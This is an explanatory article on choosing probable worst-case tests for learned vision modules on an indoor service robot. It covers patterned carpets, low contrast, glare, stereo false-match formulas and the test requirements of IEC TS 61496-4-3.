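# Testing learned vision modules for places not known in advance: how probable worst cases are chosen and what they can prove

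## What does it mean to test a vision module for a place nobody has seen?

A vision module is the part of a robot or vehicle that turns camera or depth-sensor data into statements about the scene, such as "floor" or "obstacle". Many are learned, meaning that engineers fit their behaviour to example data instead of writing rules. Manufacturers often have to judge a learned module before they know which buildings it will work in. They can test it in conditions that are hard but likely, such as patterned floors, obstacles that match the surface under them, and glare. A site's probable worst case is the hardest condition that is reasonably likely to occur there.

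A mobile robot carries linen and supplies along corridors. Its maker wants to sell it to shops, hospitals and hotels but has no customers yet. Each building where it will work is a venue, and nobody will have arranged these venues to suit the robot. Roboticists call such places unstructured environments. A camera on the front takes pictures of 640 by 480 pixels. The vision module takes the colour of each of these 307,200 pixels and estimates the probability that the pixel shows an obstacle. Pixels with a probability above a threshold, say 0.5, get the label "obstacle" and the others get "floor". A separate planner then chooses a path and a speed.

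*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) covers tests at this same boundary between perception and planning, and sorts the literature by test criteria, test scenarios and reference data. Scenarios are the hard part for the linen robot, because the scenes that matter are in buildings its maker has never entered.

To train the module, people mark the floor by hand in some thousands of images from buildings the maker can get into. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to make this average as small as possible:

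L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | x)

Here N is the number of pixels, yᵢ is the correct label of pixel i, and p_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability the network gives that label for image x. The penalty is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The sum covers only the floors in the training images, so training only indirectly determines what the module does on a carpet unlike any of them.

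The usual check is to hold some images back from training and count the share of pixels that the module labels correctly. This is a fair measure of how the module will do on more images from the same buildings. It shows much less about how the module will do in a new building, partly because an average over pixels can hide a missed object. If a bag on the floor fills 50 by 60 pixels, a module that misses it completely but labels all the other pixels correctly still scores 99.0% on that image.

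The average score also depends on the mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a toy classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% at the actual German ratio of about four cats to three dogs. Similarly, suppose the linen robot's module handles 99.5% of images correctly on plain floors and 90% on patterned carpet (the figures are invented). If 5% of the maker's test images show patterned carpet, the overall score is about 99%. In a hotel where such carpet covers four fifths of the route, it is about 92%.

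This is the easy case, because the maker has a figure for patterned carpet and can redo the calculation once it knows the hotel. If the hotel has a mirrored lift lobby and none of the maker's buildings had one, the maker has no figure to use.

*Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) reports a similar case. A dirt detector that had done well on a published dataset showed deficiencies as soon as the team developing the scrubber applied it to data from their own sites. It had trouble with prominent gaps between tiles, bright highlights, sharp shadows and dirt the colour of the floor. Unlike the linen robot's trained network, this detector fitted a statistical model to the look of the floor and reported whatever did not fit as dirt. The case is evidence that a detector can do well on a benchmark and still have trouble at a new site, but it is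 weaker evidence about how a neural network would fail on the same tiles.

More images help, but Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz, who built a tool for generating vision tests, point out that even a very large set of recorded images is not guaranteed to include all the difficulties relevant to the application. *CV-HAZOP*, a paper on checking vision test data against a list of hazards, criticizes test datasets for lacking a clear account of which challenges they include and which they leave out. A maker with 50,000 floor images cannot tell from the number whether any of them shows wet stone under a skylight. The maker lacks a measure of coverage, the share of a stated list of conditions that the tests have exercised.

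### A missed bag and a needless stop

Two errors on a floor can involve the same number of wrong pixels and have very different results. If somebody leaves a black rucksack on black rubber matting in a shop and the module labels it "floor", the robot drives into it. This is a failure to danger, an error that leaves people or property unprotected. If the module labels a large dark medallion on a hotel carpet "obstacle", the robot stops although nothing is in its way, which is a nuisance failure. The floor scrubber's detector could make both kinds of mistake with dirt. It reported tile joints as dirt when they stood out just enough, and it treated real dirt as part of the floor when its model of the floor became too broad.

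A visual hazard is a property of the scene, the light or the sensor that can make a vision module err. The matting and the medallions are both examples. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, uses the narrower term "triggering condition" for a condition that sets off hazardous behaviour even though no component has failed.

Machine-safety engineers treat the two kinds of failure very unequally. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) adopts an international specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3, for stereo cameras that guard dangerous machines. A repeating pattern in the background may force the camera system into its off state while the pattern is present, but must not lead to a failure to danger. The related term "safe failure" in IEC 61508-4, reproduced in a Schneider Electric glossary, includes cases where a safety function operates spuriously and puts the equipment into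 a safe state.

This works for a guard bolted to a wall, and the specification doesn't cover moving installations. Under the same rule, the linen robot would be kept at a standstill by a hotel corridor whose carpet repeats from end to end. Nuisance failures can make a robot useless well before they stop it completely. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) compares ways of building a robot's obstacle map from a depth camera. The baseline method stopped 4.8 times per ten metres beside glass, 5.5 times on a polished corridor floor and 8.2 times on glossy tiles in window light, where it succeeded in only 15.5% of runs. Most of those stops were presumably for false obstacles that glare had added to the map. A method that gives less weight to unreliable depth readings reduced the stops to between 0.7 and 1.45 per ten metres.

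*Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) notes that discounting unreliable readings can still leave real obstacles out of the map when large mirrors, wet floors or glass façades fill most of the view. The system therefore marks the rejected regions as unknown and slows to 0.15 metres per second when the share of unreliable readings exceeds 0.40.

The linen robot's threshold sets the same trade-off. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 will make the module catch more rucksacks, but the robot will also stop for more medallions. A test has to count both, because a module that labelled every pixel "obstacle" would pass any test that counted only failures to danger.

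### Choosing tests for unknown floors

Before choosing any tests, the maker writes down an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The linen robot's ODD might be limited to working indoors, on level floors of carpet, tile, wood or vinyl, in ordinary artificial light or daylight, at walking pace and away from stairs. Anyone can then check whether the ODD covers a flooded basement. The ODD doesn't specify how often each permitted condition occurs. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the description, because a list of conditions alone gives no basis for statistics.

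Even this modest ODD contains more scenes than anyone could try, so somebody has to decide which ones to test. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), on software testing in robotics, adopts a definition of dynamic testing as checking behaviour on a finite set of cases from a usually infinite domain.

Wiesbrock makes a strong case for representative testing, in which the test set contains normal and critical situations in proportion to how often they occur. The resulting percentage then means what a customer takes it to mean. He calls results invalid when engineers select the tests by ingenuity, without statistics about the target environment. This seems right for percentages, since a score of 80% on 200 deliberately difficult floors is not an estimate of how the robot will do in any building.

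But the linen robot's maker has no proportions to copy. It could sample hotels in general, but its first hundred robots might then all go to one chain that uses the same carpet everywhere. Proportional sampling also includes very few hard cases. A condition that appears in one image in a thousand will turn up about once in a test of a thousand images, and showing that failures are rare this way requires testing in a great many venues.

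At the other extreme, the maker could test the worst case it can imagine. The glossary of IUPAC, the chemists' union, describes a "conservative" risk assessment as one that assumes the worst possible case, which yields the highest possible value for the risk and so leads to decisions that maximise safety. For the linen robot, this case might be a black obstacle on a mirror-polished black floor, with low sun shining straight into a smeared lens. No camera-based module would cope, so the test would do little to help the maker choose between two designs. *Black Swans and Meteors*, a conference paper from chemical process safety, objects that worst-case planning is expensive and is not about risk at all, since risk is consequence multiplied by likelihood and the worst case ignores likelihood.

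Testing on probable worst cases falls between these policies. The maker picks conditions close to the hardest that venues plausibly contain, such as the medallion carpet, the rucksack on matching rubber, or afternoon sun on vinyl. These conditions and their pass criteria form a fixed stress suite that every version of the module must pass.

American oil-spill law defines the same three levels unusually precisely. The rules for spills from ships date from 1996 and are set out in the eCFR's *§ 155.1020 Definitions*. For a tanker with a full cargo of 300,000 barrels, the "average most probable discharge" is 50 barrels, the "maximum most probable discharge" is 2,500, and the "worst case discharge" is all 300,000, in bad weather. The middle figure is less than one hundredth of the worst. Because the regulator has defined "probable" in barrels, people planning for a spill don't have to argue about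 what it means.

### What "probable" adds

Vision testing has no such number. No standard appears to define "probable worst case", for robots or for vision systems generally, so the phrase means whatever its users have agreed it means. Several related terms are better established.

"Reasonably foreseeable" is a term from product and machine safety. ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk, applies it to misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Designers may not ignore what is reasonably foreseeable, but the term does not identify the hardest case, and events qualify fairly easily. For example, a burst pipe in a hotel lobby is foreseeable.

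"Worst credible" picks out an extreme, the worst event that a sensible person would still believe in. *Black Swans and Meteors* sharply criticizes the qualifier because, without an agreed definition, "credible" only moves the vagueness from one word to the other. A risk-assessment textbook, in O'Reilly's *Credible Consequences*, describes a meeting at which people laughed when someone suggested that a large airliner might crash into a reactor. The textbook then turns to the morning of 11 September 2001. Its advice is never to dismiss a consequence until someone has shown that it is not credible, which is sound but would exclude very little.

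A third related idea, the reasonable worst case, comes from the study of natural and industrial hazards. Rougier (2020), in *What is the ‘Reasonable Worst Case’?*, describes it as an example event that represents a whole class of hazard, mainly so that people can compare classes. His account depends on events having a size, as floods and oil spills do, so that a planner can move up the scale until events become too rare to plan for. It is much less clear how to define the size of a carpet pattern. A pattern that looks bold to people may be easy for a particular network and a faint one hard, so the maker cannot rank its floors from mild to severe without first knowing something about the module.

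Calling a worst case "probable" sets a minimum likelihood, which can be measured per venue or across all the venues a maker sells to. Suppose one hotel in twenty has a medallion carpet. Any single hotel is unlikely to have one, but if a maker sells to a hundred hotels that choose their carpets independently, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A maker that doesn't state which measure it uses can therefore justify either including the carpet in its list of probable worst cases or leaving it out.

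The maker does not have a figure like one in twenty, so it has to estimate it. It can look at carpet catalogues and the photographs hotels publish, and it can ask people who clean hotels for a living. Estimating is normal practice even when a venue is available. *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, describes a ten-month campaign in which a small company moved a disinfection robot out of the laboratory and into its working environment. The engineers recorded estimates of the likelihood and severity of each hazardous event in risk worksheets. The company also ran exploratory tests on site, in which one developer tried to break the robot, and these helped to find corner cases that the risk assessment could have missed. The linen robot's maker has to make the same estimates without a site where it can correct them.

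The module's engineers need a defensible way to choose the conditions to list, working from what they know about cameras, networks and buildings in general. They also need to know what passing every test on the list proves about a hotel that nobody has visited, including its unlisted conditions, which occur in use but which nobody thought to write down.

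## Why do patterned floors, low contrast and glare cause errors?

A depth camera can report an obstacle on an empty carpet even when all its parts work as designed. The error comes from how a stereo camera measures distance, and engineers can calculate its size when the floor has a repeating pattern.

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. The distance between them is the baseline, B. A point in the scene lands at slightly different horizontal positions in the left and right images, and this shift, the disparity d, is larger for nearer points. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the depth Z as

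Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels.

For each pixel in the left image, software has to find the pixel in the right image that shows the same point. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains a simple method, block matching. The software slides a small window around the left pixel along the same row of the right image and keeps the shift, or disparity, at which the two windows differ least. In the book's example, random texture covers three flat surfaces at different depths. The method finds mean disparities of 5.03, 15.03 and 25.04 pixels, and the true values are 5, 15 and 25. Most errors lie in a band around the edges of the nearer surfaces, where one window covers two depths.

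Random texture is ideal for this method because no two patches look alike. On a carpet with a small repeating motif, a window matches just as well one motif to the left or right of the correct place. *DepthVanish* (2025), a paper on fooling stereo cameras, expresses this as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where C(x, d) measures how badly the windows differ when pixel x is matched at disparity d, s is the period of the pattern in pixels, and n is any whole number.

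### How far off a false match is

Suppose a pattern with period p lies on a surface that faces the cameras at depth Z. The correct disparity is f × B / Z, and one period of the pattern takes up f × p / Z pixels in the image. A match that is k periods off therefore has the disparity

d' = f × (B ± k × p) / Z

Putting d' into the depth formula gives the false depth:

Z' = f × B / d' = Z × B / (B ± k × p)

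The focal length cancels out, so a camera with more pixels has the same false depths. RealSense's *Tuning depth cameras for best performance* gives the D435's baseline as 5 cm. With that baseline and a surface 2 m away whose pattern repeats every 2 cm, a match one period off puts the surface at either 2 × 5/7 = 1.43 m, a phantom obstacle, or 2 × 5/3 = 3.33 m, a phantom hole. A match two periods off puts it at 1.11 m or 10 m.

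The formula also applies to a floor, even though a floor doesn't face the camera. The search for matches runs along image rows, and all points of a level floor in one row are at the same depth as long as the camera isn't leaning to one side. The period to use is therefore the pattern's period from left to right across the robot's path.

A false match moves a point along its line of sight. If the linen robot's camera is 60 cm above the floor, a floor point that appears at five sevenths of its true distance also appears only five sevenths of the way down, or 17 cm above the floor. The false match on the far side appears 40 cm below the floor. Neither height depends on Z, so the same carpet can look like a step or a pit at any distance. With 30 cm tiles, B − p is negative, so a false match cannot create a phantom hole, but it can make a floor 2 m away appear to be 29 cm away.

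In *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel® RealSense™ Depth Cameras D400 Series*, Intel engineers Zhao, Nie and colleagues show photographs of such errors on a ventilation louver and on a camping mat with vertical stripes. They describe "ghost objects" nearer than the real surface, or missing depth, but don't mention phantom holes. In *Shallow depth information at edge of objects*, jonasdieker (2024) asked about stray patches of depth. RealSense support suggested a repeating pattern as the cause and gave floor and ceiling tiles as examples.

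The usual defence is to compare the best match with the second best and discard both if they are too similar. This replaces a false depth with a gap. According to RealSense's guide, false depth is much worse than no depth for an autonomous robot, but too strict a setting can hide a real obstacle. The planner still has to treat each gap either as an obstacle or as free floor.

When several matches are equally good, small disturbances determine which one the algorithm chooses. *A Comparative Evaluation of SGM Variants* (2019) found that several stereo algorithms handled repeating patterns about equally well when the two images were perfectly aligned, but that alignment errors could make the same areas ambiguous. A camera that passes a factory test on patterned carpet could therefore fail on the same carpet after a trolley knocks the camera out of alignment.

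### Low contrast

Now suppose the robot drops a folded white sheet on pale vinyl. Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, relative to the background:

K = |I_object − I_floor| / I_floor

where I is the light that reaches the camera. If the vinyl reflects 80% of the light and the sheet 80.8%, K is 0.01 under even lighting.

Whether a camera can pick up this difference depends on noise. A pixel measures light by counting the electrons that the light releases. The count varies at random from one picture to the next, even in constant light, and for an average count of Q the typical variation is √Q. Suppose software looks for an edge by comparing the average of m pixels on one side with the average of m pixels on the other. The true difference is K × Q and its random error is about √(2Q/m), so the ratio of signal to noise is

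R = K × √(m × Q / 2)

With K = 0.01 and 100 pixels on each side, a well-lit floor with a count of 10,000 gives a ratio of 7.1, and the edge is clear. In a dim corridor with a count of 400, the ratio is 1.4. Noise alone will produce differences of that size at many of the thousands of places in an image where an edge might be.

Amplifying the image doesn't solve the problem of low contrast, because it amplifies the noise too. RealSense recommends adjusting the exposure time before the gain, since higher gain adds electronic noise, but a longer exposure on a moving robot blurs the image. Rounding can remove the remaining contrast. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, and on a dark floor at level 40, a 1% difference is less than half a level.

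Shading and shadows can make an edge visible even when the colours match. Under a single lamp, a white box on a white floor has a darker side and casts a shadow, so some of its outline usually stays visible. Soft light from many directions weakens the shadow, and a flat object such as the sheet has almost no side. The probable worst case for low contrast therefore has to specify the obstacle's shape and the direction of the light as well as the two colours.

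Low contrast and repeating patterns also cause errors in stereo matching. *Meaningful Matches in Stereovision* (2011) identifies poorly textured regions, where noise is stronger than the signal, as the main cause of matching errors. *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) distinguishes uniform surfaces, where all matches are equally poor, from repeating patterns, which produce several good but false matches. Software can discard the poor matches, but some applications then fill the gaps with guesses from neighbouring pixels. The pixels around the sheet all show floor, so filling the gap would remove the obstacle from the depth image, which is a failure to danger.

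### Glare

People use "glare" for several effects, and each one calls for a different test.

Saturation is the simplest way that glare causes errors. A pixel can record brightness only up to a limit, and any brighter light produces the same maximum value. Suppose sunlit vinyl sends twice that limit to the camera, and a pale cable lying on it sends one and a half times the limit. The cable has a contrast of 25% against the vinyl, but both come out pure white, so the cable disappears from the image.

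A camera with automatic exposure responds to glare by darkening the whole picture. RealSense warns that when the sun is in view, everything else can suddenly become black, so glare in one part of the image causes low contrast in the rest. In its guide, RealSense suggests setting the exposure from the lower half of the image. This helps when the sun is in a window, but much less when its reflection is on the floor, because the floor is in that half.

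Stray light works differently. Some of the light from a bright lamp scatters off dust, smears and the glass surfaces of the lens, and spreads over the sensor. If it adds an amount V everywhere, the contrast becomes

K' = |I_object − I_floor| / (I_floor + V)

When V is four times the light from the floor, a contrast of 20% falls to 4%. The lamp can be far from the obstacle in the image, or even outside the picture. RealSense recommends shielding the lenses with baffles when the camera points at or near the sun.

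Mirror images are the hardest to deal with because they look like real objects. In a polished floor, a lamp 2.5 m above the surface appears 2.5 m below it, since the reflected light reaches the lens along the same line as light from a real lamp there. A stereo camera can match the reflection perfectly and report a hole in the floor. Often the same pixels show both the floor's texture and the reflection, so two depths fit them. In the RealSense support thread *D415*, a reply explains that reflections of nearby lights on glossy tables, floors and tiles can make depth harder to read accurately. For a module that labels single images, the problem is instead that a patch of floor looks like a lamp or a chair.

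### Sensors that supply their own light

Many stereo cameras project infrared dots onto the scene. The dots add texture to blank surfaces, and their irregular pattern helps the camera tell one carpet motif from the next. Zhao and colleagues note that lines on a flat surface can cause false depth when bright sun washes out the dots. A patterned carpet may therefore be harmless in the middle of a hotel corridor but cause phantom obstacles beside the window.

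*Enhancing Robotic Perception and Adaptability through Sensor Fusion and Origami-Inspired Designs* (Chandra, Jose and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of depth pixels that such a camera leaves empty. Over three runs in each place, the average was 21% in an indoor corridor without texture and 48% in a sunlit outdoor area. Adding readings from a laser scanner reduced these gaps to 11% and 18%. The figures don't show how many of the remaining depths were wrong.

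The dots can also make the software detect obstacles that aren't there. Dusty Robotics, whose robots print on floors at job sites, explains that in dim light or on reflective floors the dots dominate the cameras' images. If the two cameras have drifted slightly out of alignment, the software can mistake the dots or their reflections for an obstacle. A robot that turns on the spot may then detect a ring of phantom obstacles around itself. The company's remedy is to switch off the projector, but this weakens detection of surfaces without texture, such as plain walls. In a dim hospital corridor with plain walls and a polished floor, either setting could cause errors.

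Time-of-flight sensors measure how long light takes to travel to a surface and back. Depth is then c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and t is the travel time. This involves no matching, so neither a repeating carpet nor an obstacle the colour of the floor is a problem in itself. However, very dark surfaces return little light, and a polished floor can reflect the light onto a wall, which lengthens its path and makes the floor seem too deep. Some time-of-flight cameras calculate t from the phase of light whose brightness rises and falls. Because the phase repeats, different depths can give the same reading, as they can when matching a repeating pattern. At 20 million cycles a second, the readings repeat every 7.5 m, so a wall 9 m away can produce a reading of 1.5 m.

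*Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (Xue, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several sensors on reflective floors. A Kinect v1, which projects a pattern, left large gaps in its measurements of the floor. A RealSense D455 stereo camera mismatched points between its two images and gave depths that the team considered useless. The paper shows example images of these failures but gives no error rates. A single-beam laser scanner was unaffected when its beam met the floor at angles between 90 and 30 degrees. But a beam from a sensor 60 cm high meets the floor 3 m ahead at about 11 degrees, and polished surfaces reflect more like mirrors at such shallow angles.

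### Learned modules on reflective floors

Engineers can derive the errors above because they know the software's rule. A learned module has no such rule, and training makes it use any regularity in the images that lowers the average penalty. Suppose that 95 of every 100 strongly outlined patches on the training floors were real objects. If nothing else in the images separates objects from decoration, the module gets the lowest penalty by giving every such patch a 0.95 probability of being an object. In a hotel with hundreds of carpet medallions and very few bags, a robot with this module stops repeatedly, even if the medallions don't repeat or shine and the light is excellent.

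The main experiment by Xue and colleagues tested learned methods on reflective floors. They mounted one ordinary camera on a small robot, 60 cm above the floor, and recorded 223 video sequences in 15 indoor scenes. The sequences show 42 kinds of obstacle, such as cables, glasses and phones, all low enough for a horizontal laser scanner to miss. The team trained each method on 1,711 images and tested it on 1,709 images from scenes not used in training, much as the linen robot's maker trains in some buildings and sells to others.

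Four of the methods are neural networks that label every pixel: FCN, ENet, BiSeNet and DeepLab v3+. The other two are the team's own and score rectangular regions that might contain an object. The earlier one uses only appearance, and the new one adds geometry. An obstacle counts as found if a method labels more than half of its pixels as obstacle.

| Method | Obstacles found | False obstacles per image | Obstacle pixels labelled correctly | Floor pixels labelled "obstacle" |
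|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 54.3% | 1.15 | 48.4% | 0.78% |
| ENet | 51.4% | 55.22 | 64.9% | 0.96% |
| BiSeNet | 64.9% | 5.37 | 77.0% | 4.33% |
| DeepLab v3+ | 52.0% | 2.48 | 68.1% | 0.28% |
| Earlier method (appearance) | 61.7% | 3.46 | 47.0% | 2.01% |
| New method (appearance and geometry) | 77.5% | 1.87 | 74.2% | 1.98% |

DeepLab v3+ mislabelled only 0.28% of the floor pixels, but it still produced about 2.5 false obstacles per image and missed 48% of the real ones. ENet mislabelled under 1% of the floor pixels, but its errors were scattered and produced 55 false obstacles per image.

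The team attributes BiSeNet's false obstacles to floor texture. One part of the network keeps fine detail and the part that handles context fails to remove it, so false obstacles appear in high-contrast areas of the floor. All four networks had trouble with another test image, which shows a round stool on a floor with several textures and little visible reflection. Almost every method also missed part of a mop that looked similar to the floor. The study was about glossy floors, but patterns and low contrast also caused errors.

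The new method uses the robot's movement to tell reflections from objects. From wheel measurements of the distance travelled between two images, the software calculates how far a point on the floor should have shifted in the picture. A point on a real obstacle is above the floor and shifts more, while a point in a mirror image appears to lie below the floor and shifts less. The method found 64.5% of the obstacles using appearance alone and 77.5% with geometry added, at almost the same number of false obstacles. This is the best-controlled comparison in the study, and it suggests that a single image often doesn't contain enough information to separate a reflection from an object. The method took 9.8 seconds per image on a desktop computer, which is too slow for a moving robot.

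Motion blur reduced these gains. At the strongest simulated level, the share of obstacles the new method found fell from 77.5% to 57.3%. A long exposure in a dim corridor might cause a similar drop.

The table is weaker evidence about how much harm reflections do, because the study has no matching set of matt floors. Some of the misses may come from the small training set, the new scenes or the size of the obstacles. The error on floor pixels also differed between methods. It was set at about 2% for the study's own two methods, while DeepLab v3+ ran at 0.28% and might have found more obstacles with a lower threshold. All four networks date from 2018 or earlier, and there appears to be no comparable test of segmentation models from 2025 or 2026 on reflective floors.

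### Texture and context in newer depth models

Recent measurements exist for monocular depth models, which estimate depth from a single image. These models have no second view to match, so they rely on how scenes in their training data usually looked.

*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models that estimate depth from a single image, using computer-generated scenes. The study changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the material of an object, and measured how much the error in that object's depth varied. Changing the lighting made little difference, even with strong shadows. Changing the materials of everything in the scene made the error vary about twice as much as changing the lighting did (0.37 against 0.18 on the study's scale). The average error was almost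 the same in the two cases (1.71 and 1.72), so a test that reported only averages would have missed this difference in variation.

A material swap might give a chair the texture of floor tiles. The chair keeps its shape and a person can still judge its depth, so the models probably struggle because the combination of shape and surface is unfamiliar. The study scored chairs, desks, cabinets, fish and cacti, so it is better evidence about texture in general than about floors.

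Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of illusions painted on flat or nearly flat surfaces, such as street art that looks like a pit, and cut four close-up crops from each. They measured how much curvature each model's depth map contained inside the painted area, where there should be almost none. In a control comparison, the score was about 861 for an illusion and about 54 for the same image with the illusion edited out. Over the whole collection, the existing models scored between 460 and 2,083.

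The crops show the effect of context. In one example, Depth Anything V2, a widely used model, correctly predicts a flat road from the whole street scene, but predicts a large obstacle when given only the painted part of the road. The linen robot's camera, tilted down towards a carpet, produces pictures much more like the crop than the whole scene. But artists designed these paintings to deceive people, and most hotel carpets are much milder. For an ordinary hotel, the paintings are closer to the hardest imaginable case than to a probable worst case.

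A second view helps greatly with this kind of picture. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) introduced another set of illusions and found that they consistently misled monocular models. On that set, Nguyen and colleagues report that Depth Anything V2, a monocular model, was wrong by more than five pixels of disparity on 30.6% of the illusion area, compared with 3.0% for RAFT-Stereo, a learned stereo model. A printed picture looks the same from both lenses, so matching the two views gives the depth of the surface it is printed on. A large medallion that doesn't repeat may therefore be easy for a stereo camera and hard for a single one, while the reverse may be true of a fine repeating weave.

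The false-match formula is also a poor guide to how a learned stereo model will behave. In *DepthVanish*, the model estimated the distance to a patch with a simple repeating pattern as 7.1 m, when the true distance was 7 m. The paper attributes this to repetition within a small patch creating too little ambiguity. A carpet that fills the view might create more, but only testing the model on such a carpet would show whether it does.

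Training can reduce a module's sensitivity to patterns, but it risks making the module flatten real objects too. Nguyen and colleagues retrained Depth Anything V2 on their illusions and cut its score from 995 to 59. When they left out the part of the training that protects the rest of the scene, the flattening spread to real objects and distorted them. They did not test the retrained model on real hazards such as potholes, kerbs and speed bumps. When Nugent and colleagues added an unusual bump to a desk, the UniDepthV2 model made a similar error and predicted a flat desktop, as most desks have. A robot making this error on a hotel floor would miss an obstacle in plain view.

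A model with a lower average error can still do worse on a particular kind of surface. In the tests by Nugent and colleagues, Depth Anything V2 had a lower average error than its predecessor (1.69 against 1.88). But on the painted illusions, the largest general version of V2 added about twice as much false structure as the largest version of its predecessor, scoring 995 against 495. Part of the gap may come from V2's sharper depth maps, since the score counts any curvature. An engineer who examined only the light, the lens and the floor would have had no reason to expect the two models to differ.

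## How is a worst case worked out when the algorithm is understood?

A stereo camera that guards a factory machine has a simpler job than the linen robot's vision module. In an example from IEC TS 61496-4-3, walls or fences close off two sides of a robot arm's workstation and a stereo camera watches the other two. The arm stops if anything enters the detection zone, a set volume of space, so the camera doesn't have to tell a person from a trolley.

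The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the specification covers both the analysis that finds the hardest conditions for such a camera and the tests based on it. An engineer who knows how the camera matches its two images can follow much of the analysis on paper.

### Grey test pieces on a grey floor

The tests use simple shapes in place of people. A cylinder 14 mm across represents a finger, a cone that widens from 50 to 117 mm over a metre represents a leg, and a 200 mm ball on a stick represents the thickness of a body. The substitution is reasonable because block matching only compares patches of brightness, and a leg and a cone of the same size and shade produce much the same patches.

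The usual background is a flat grey surface that scatters back 27 to 33% of the light falling on it. In the low-contrast test, the test piece must reflect light within the same range. Testers then repeat the test with a black piece that reflects less than 5%, a white one that reflects more than 70%, and one made of the retro-reflective material used on safety vests. A black piece reflects so little light to the camera that noise can hide its surface. Retro-reflective material can send a lamp's light straight back and saturate the camera's pixels.

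Each of the four kinds of piece goes in the centre and in the corner of the image, at the shortest, middle and longest working distances, which makes 24 combinations. The device has to detect the piece both at rest and at speeds up to 1.6 m/s.

If the device has two cameras, the cylinder or cone must also lie parallel to the baseline. This direction makes matching hard because the long edges of the piece run along the image rows, so a window that slides along a row contains nearly the same picture at every position.

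An annex on contrast shows that a ball of exactly the same grey as the floor is not quite the hardest case. Under even light from a large ceiling, the brightness of a point on the ball is

I(φ) = I × (1 + cos φ) / 2

where I is the brightness at the top of the ball and φ is the angle between the surface at that point and the horizontal. The sides of the ball are half as bright as the top. Averaged over the disc that a camera sees from above, an equally grey ball comes out at five sixths of the floor's brightness, or 17% darker. The annex puts the theoretical minimum of contrast where the two averages are equal. By this formula, the hardest ball for a floor that reflects 30% is one that reflects 36%.

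The tolerance on the grey surfaces therefore allows two laboratories to run tests of quite different difficulty. A 33% ball on a 27% floor is within 2% of the floor's average brightness, while a 27% ball on a 33% floor is 32% darker than its floor's average, and both pairs are permitted. The annex also states that this kind of lighting is not always the worst case and that the manufacturer may have to analyse others.

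### Patterns that suit the algorithm

For repeating backgrounds, the specification shows a checkerboard, circles, a square grid and a hexagonal grid as examples, but gives no dimensions. The manufacturer has to work out the size, shape and contrast of the pattern from the device's stereo algorithm.

Suppose two cameras 20 cm apart hang 4 m above a floor with a repeating pattern, and guard the space 2 to 3.5 m below them. If the software matches points one period off, the false-match formula for stereo cameras puts the floor 4 × 20 / (20 + p) metres away, where p is the period in centimetres. This is inside the guarded space when p is between 2.9 and 20 cm. Finer patterns can produce the same error through matches several periods off. But if the focal length is 800 pixels, a 1 cm period covers only two pixels at this distance, and anything finer mostly blurs into an even grey. The engineer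 can therefore concentrate on periods between 1 and 20 cm, whatever the pattern depicts.

A hand disappearing from the depth image is more dangerous than a phantom object in the guarded space, which only stops the arm. If a hand above a patterned floor fills only part of a matching window and the pattern fills the rest, the software may discard the depth as ambiguous. A faint pattern may be worse than a bold one, because a bold pattern will probably set off the device's check for repetition and stop the machine, whereas a fainter one might spoil the match without setting off the check.

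The height of the hand also matters. With a 5 cm pattern, the false floor is 3.2 m from the cameras, or 80 cm above the real floor. If the manufacturer sets the software to filter out surfaces at that height, to avoid needless stops, the device will also miss a real hand there. The specification requires testers to find the worst distance between the test piece and the pattern by measurement rather than by calculation alone.

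If a pattern only weakens detection and doesn't prevent it completely, the device has five seconds to switch the machine off.

The quality of the analysis is therefore very important, and the group that drafted the specification was concerned about it. The specification's introduction recommends independent expert review and calls the devices unsuitable for safety use unless a high level of confidence can be established.

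### Working within the limits and stopping outside them

The specification sets two levels of difficulty, each with its own pass criterion. Within the stated limits, the device has to keep working. Outside them, it may stop the machine but must not fail to danger. The light tests illustrate this, with illumination (the amount of light falling on a surface) given in lux (lx). A typical office has about 500 lx.

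| Light | Device must keep working | Device must not fail to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp on the background | 1,500 lx | 3,000 lx |
| Incandescent lamp shining at the cameras | 1,500 lx | 3,000 lx |
| Fluorescent lamp shining at the cameras | 750 lx | 3,000 lx |
| Dim light | 100 lx | Fading to darkness |
| Direct sunlight on the background | No requirement | 100,000 lx |

In some of these tests, the lamp's beam moves slowly across the background. In another, a shadow larger than the smallest object the device must detect falls on the background. For sunlight, the manufacturer can either analyse the optics and electronics or test the device with a suitable light source.

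Most tests in the middle column use the white test piece on the grey background, which is fairly easy to see. Those in the right-hand column use grey on grey. The specification doesn't require a camera that works in full sun, so a device that shuts the machine down at 2,000 lx can pass. If the manufacturer claims higher limits, the tests must use them.

Under this arrangement, the test programme includes both the probable worst case and the worst case anyone can imagine, but the machine has to keep running only in the probable one. The light levels that separate the two are based on EN 12464-1, a European standard for lighting indoor workplaces, so "probable" roughly means the light in a properly lit factory. The linen robot's maker could write its own pass criteria in the same way. The robot would have to finish its route on a patterned carpet within the ODD, but on a mirrored floor outside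 the ODD it would only have to avoid hitting anything.

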